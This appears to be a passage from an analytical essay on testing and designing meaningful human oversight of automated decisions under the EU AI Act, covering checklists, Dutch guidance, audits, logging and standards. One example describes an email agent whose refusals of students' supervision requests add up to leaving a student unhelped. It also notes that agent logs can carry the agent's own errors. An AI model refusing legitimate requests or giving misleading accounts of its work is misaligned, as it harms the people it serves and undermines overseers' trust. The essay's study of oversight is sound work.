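The right mark also changes with the software. Suppose an update reduces the wrong recommendations from 100 to 10. If the careful official still catches 60% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right recommendations, the overrides now prevent losses of 30 units but cause losses of 49.5, so the same official has gone from helping the office to harming it. A test result therefore can't be carried over to a new version.

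*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also notes that tests need specialists in experimental methods and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Some aims lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The paper considers starting with a checklist and running experiments only if the checklist results are unclear. That would save money, but an office could pass the checklist even if its official never catches an error. It would be better to reserve the experiments for decisions that can do the most harm.

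Walter's comparison avoids a universal pass mark, because the office would only have to show that its decisions are better with the overseer than without. But whether they are better depends on how much weight a wrongly stopped payment gets relative to a correctly stopped one. The office has an interest in setting that weight low, so Green's public review would be a reasonable place to decide it.

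### The EDPS checklist and the Dutch tool

Regulators have started to write down what good oversight would involve. In May 2026 the EDPS issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which has about 40 items that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It includes a maximum workload per shift, a rule that overseers do nothing else while overseeing, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Overseers would have authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Managers would receive figures such as overseers' error detection rate, and would regularly plant anomalies to keep overseers alert.

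The items on time and authority are much more specific than Article 14, though each institution would set its own workload limit. The items on understanding are less convincing. They include confidence scores and plain-language summaries, and in experiments neither reliably helps people catch errors.

The EDPS list has no item on whether the overseer has any information about the case that the system lacks. One item even recommends hiding sensitive data that the overseer does not strictly need. This protects privacy, but an overzealous designer might hide the illness that explains a gap in someone's earnings. The EDPS presents the list as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be used until it is fixed.

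In its consultation draft on Article 22 of the GDPR, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. In one example, software flags an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, although the employee had a dentist's appointment that morning. In another, an address field is empty because the person lives at a protected address. A reviewer who saw only the software's data could not resolve either case.

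The Dutch authority also recognises that asking for more information can distress the person concerned, and that data-protection law limits what an organisation may collect. Reviewers therefore need training in when to ask and what the alternatives are. The authority declines to say how much time a review should take because that depends on the decision, but it wants organisations to examine daily targets and average caseloads.

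One of its suggestions is to mix in files on people the algorithm did not select. Suppose an official receives 40 files that the fraud software flagged, of which 4 are wrong, and 10 random files from claimants who are nearly all honest. If the official can't tell the two groups apart, stopping payments would be a mistake in about 14 of the 50 cases, or 28%. That is well above the one-in-six threshold, so stopping every payment is no longer sensible, and an official without evidence has to look for some.

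But if the office hides which files the software flagged, officials can't use that information. The office could instead ask officials for their own judgment first and then show them the flag. The authority also suggests this method for testing whether reviewers are able to exercise their own judgment. It takes more time per file, so it may be practical only for a sample.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance is not binding, but an organisation that ignored it could find it harder to persuade the authority that its reviewers do more than sign off on decisions.

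### Checking the overseers

Johann Laux proposes designing AI oversight around "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit terms of office, require officials to give reasons, divide decisions among several people and let courts review the result. Laux applies similar principles to AI oversight because overseers may also lack competence or have bad incentives.

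Laux's principles are a better starting point than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only one bias and relies on the overseer being aware of it. They would also help counter prejudice, laziness and pressure from managers. However, a second overseer may have the same blind spots as the first.

Suppose two officials independently use the stronger file check from the earlier example, and the office rejects a recommendation if either of them flags it. Together they catch 84% of errors and reject just under 10% of correct recommendations, which adds about 77 units to what one official achieves. But if both make the same mistakes because they read the same misleading record, the second official adds nothing. Giving the second official different evidence or a different job would often be more useful.

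*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight among three groups. One corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, these might be a radiologist who corrects a report, a designer who notices that the software is getting worse, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. With this arrangement, the hospital could discover that a radiologist misses the same kind of error every week, but a small employer is unlikely to have enough staff for it.

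### Limits set before an AI agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes setting boundaries before an AI agent acts. A person would write an agenda of rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person would compare the agent's actions with the agenda and revise the agenda for the next run.

The paper's example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. As instructed, it declines low-priority requests, including students' requests for supervision. Each refusal may look reasonable, but together they leave a student without help. The head can discover the pattern by reading the record and then tell the agent to treat such requests differently.

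This saves a great deal of time but does little to improve the inspector's evidence. The inspector relies on the agent's logs and justifications, and if the agent misread a wage record, its log may contain the same mistake. The rule that the agent must stop when uncertain also fails if the agent is confidently wrong. In the benefits office, an inspector would need to compare some of the agent's files with the original documents.

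The paper assumes by default that the deployer writes the agenda, which also raises a legal difficulty. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider, and it is unclear whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification. If it did, a careful deployer that wrote its own agenda would have more legal duties than one that accepted the default settings.

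The paper concedes that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", producing documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. It argues that its requirements would make this pretence easier to recognise, but does not claim they would prevent it. It concludes that current agents do not appear to meet those requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on them.

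### Records that show whether oversight was possible

A log may record that an official approved a recommendation at 10:42 but not whether the official could have stopped it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a record must also establish that a person had authority at that moment and enough time to use it. More generally, a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about events only if it identifies their legal category and the relation between them that determines the answer.

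Suppose one AI agent reads confidential documents about a company takeover and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions may be permitted. An overseer needs to know whether the message contained information from the documents, and can't tell that from a list of the two actions, even if nobody has tampered with the list.

Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A complete record can still be false, and a person with authority and time can still decide badly. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from increasingly detailed records, but has not yet reported results.

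A Dutch case shows why such records would be useful. According to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, the data-protection regulator was concerned that tax staff did not always intervene meaningfully after software had selected a case, or that the authority had been unable to prove that they did. Uber had the same problem of proof in Amsterdam. A benefits office could avoid it by recording which documents each official could see, which they opened, and how long they had before the decision took effect. These records would not give the official any new evidence, but a claimant's lawyer could use them to show that the official had none.

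### Selective referral and random audits

Sending only doubtful cases to a person saves attention, and the person can learn something about a case from the fact that it was referred. The law more readily allows this if the software decides only whom to look at. In 2024 the Dutch government asked the regulator about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection. The regulator's reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), set out additional safeguards. According to an answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the selection needs no specific legal basis if it only helps decide whether to ask questions or gather information. Any consequences for the person concerned must follow only after meaningful human handling, and further conditions apply.

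A benefits office could follow the same principle by letting software approve routine claims but never stop a payment. This would protect claimants from accusations that no person has reviewed, but it would save less time than also letting the software stop payments in cases it classifies as clear.

Either version relies on the system, or the organisation that configures it, to refer the right cases. Article 14 contains no explicit duty to refer doubtful cases. An office may gain by referring too few cases, to save on reviews, or too many, to shift blame. Checking only the referred cases can't reveal that too few were referred, because the missing cases aren't among them.

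Random audits could reveal when an office has quietly cut the number of doubtful files it refers. In the earlier example, the software referred 400 doubtful recommendations and left 600 others, which contained 20 errors. An auditor who investigated 200 of those 600 at random would expect to find about 7 errors. If the office referred only 100 of the doubtful files, chosen at random, the other 900 recommendations would contain about 80 errors, and a sample of 200 would include about 18. Chance would seldom hide a difference that large.

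The auditor would have to investigate each sampled case beyond the software's own data, because checking the decision against that data would only repeat its errors. Someone outside the office should draw the sample. The EDPS checklist includes sampling decision logs, with 10% as an example, but a log won't contain the employer's explanation for a strange wage record.

### The standard for Article 14

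A harmonised standard could make some of these proposals ordinary practice. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's page on the website of the German standards body DIN. A draft on logging from the same series, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Following either draft does not yet give providers a presumption of compliance.

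The oversight draft has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For biometric identification, it also covers the independence of reviewers. The draft goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which mentions neither overload nor testing.

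Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider may treat a warning about automation bias as proof that overseers are aware of it. A test for the bias would help, but the testers would have to give participants some evidence besides the system's output, because without such evidence, following the output could be sensible. No clause heading in the draft covers evidence about the individual case, and providers can't use a standard to control how many files a deployer assigns to each official.

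ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to its German listing. The guidance may help organisations design oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### Whether stricter duties only produce paperwork

All these proposals would create more documents, which an organisation can produce without improving its decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, without concrete standards, a firm could defend almost any arrangement after the fact. Small businesses without compliance staff might avoid AI altogether because they couldn't tell what the law required.

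Requiring officials to justify in writing every rejection of the software's recommendation can also make oversight worse, because approving is then easier. Green lists such justifications among measures that deserve testing. An office that tried them could also require reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the software was not always easier.

The objection is strongest against duties to have a policy, a training course or a named overseer, and weaker against duties to show results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and an office can't prove that with a manual. Nor can it easily improve its results on tests with planted errors and random audits without changing how its officials work.

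An agency that tests its officials with planted errors could cheat by making the errors obvious or encouraging officials to reject more files. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, count wrongful rejections as well as missed errors, and draw the audit sample. This would cost money, but a regulator with those figures could stop asking for some documents, such as certificates showing that staff had attended a course on automation bias.
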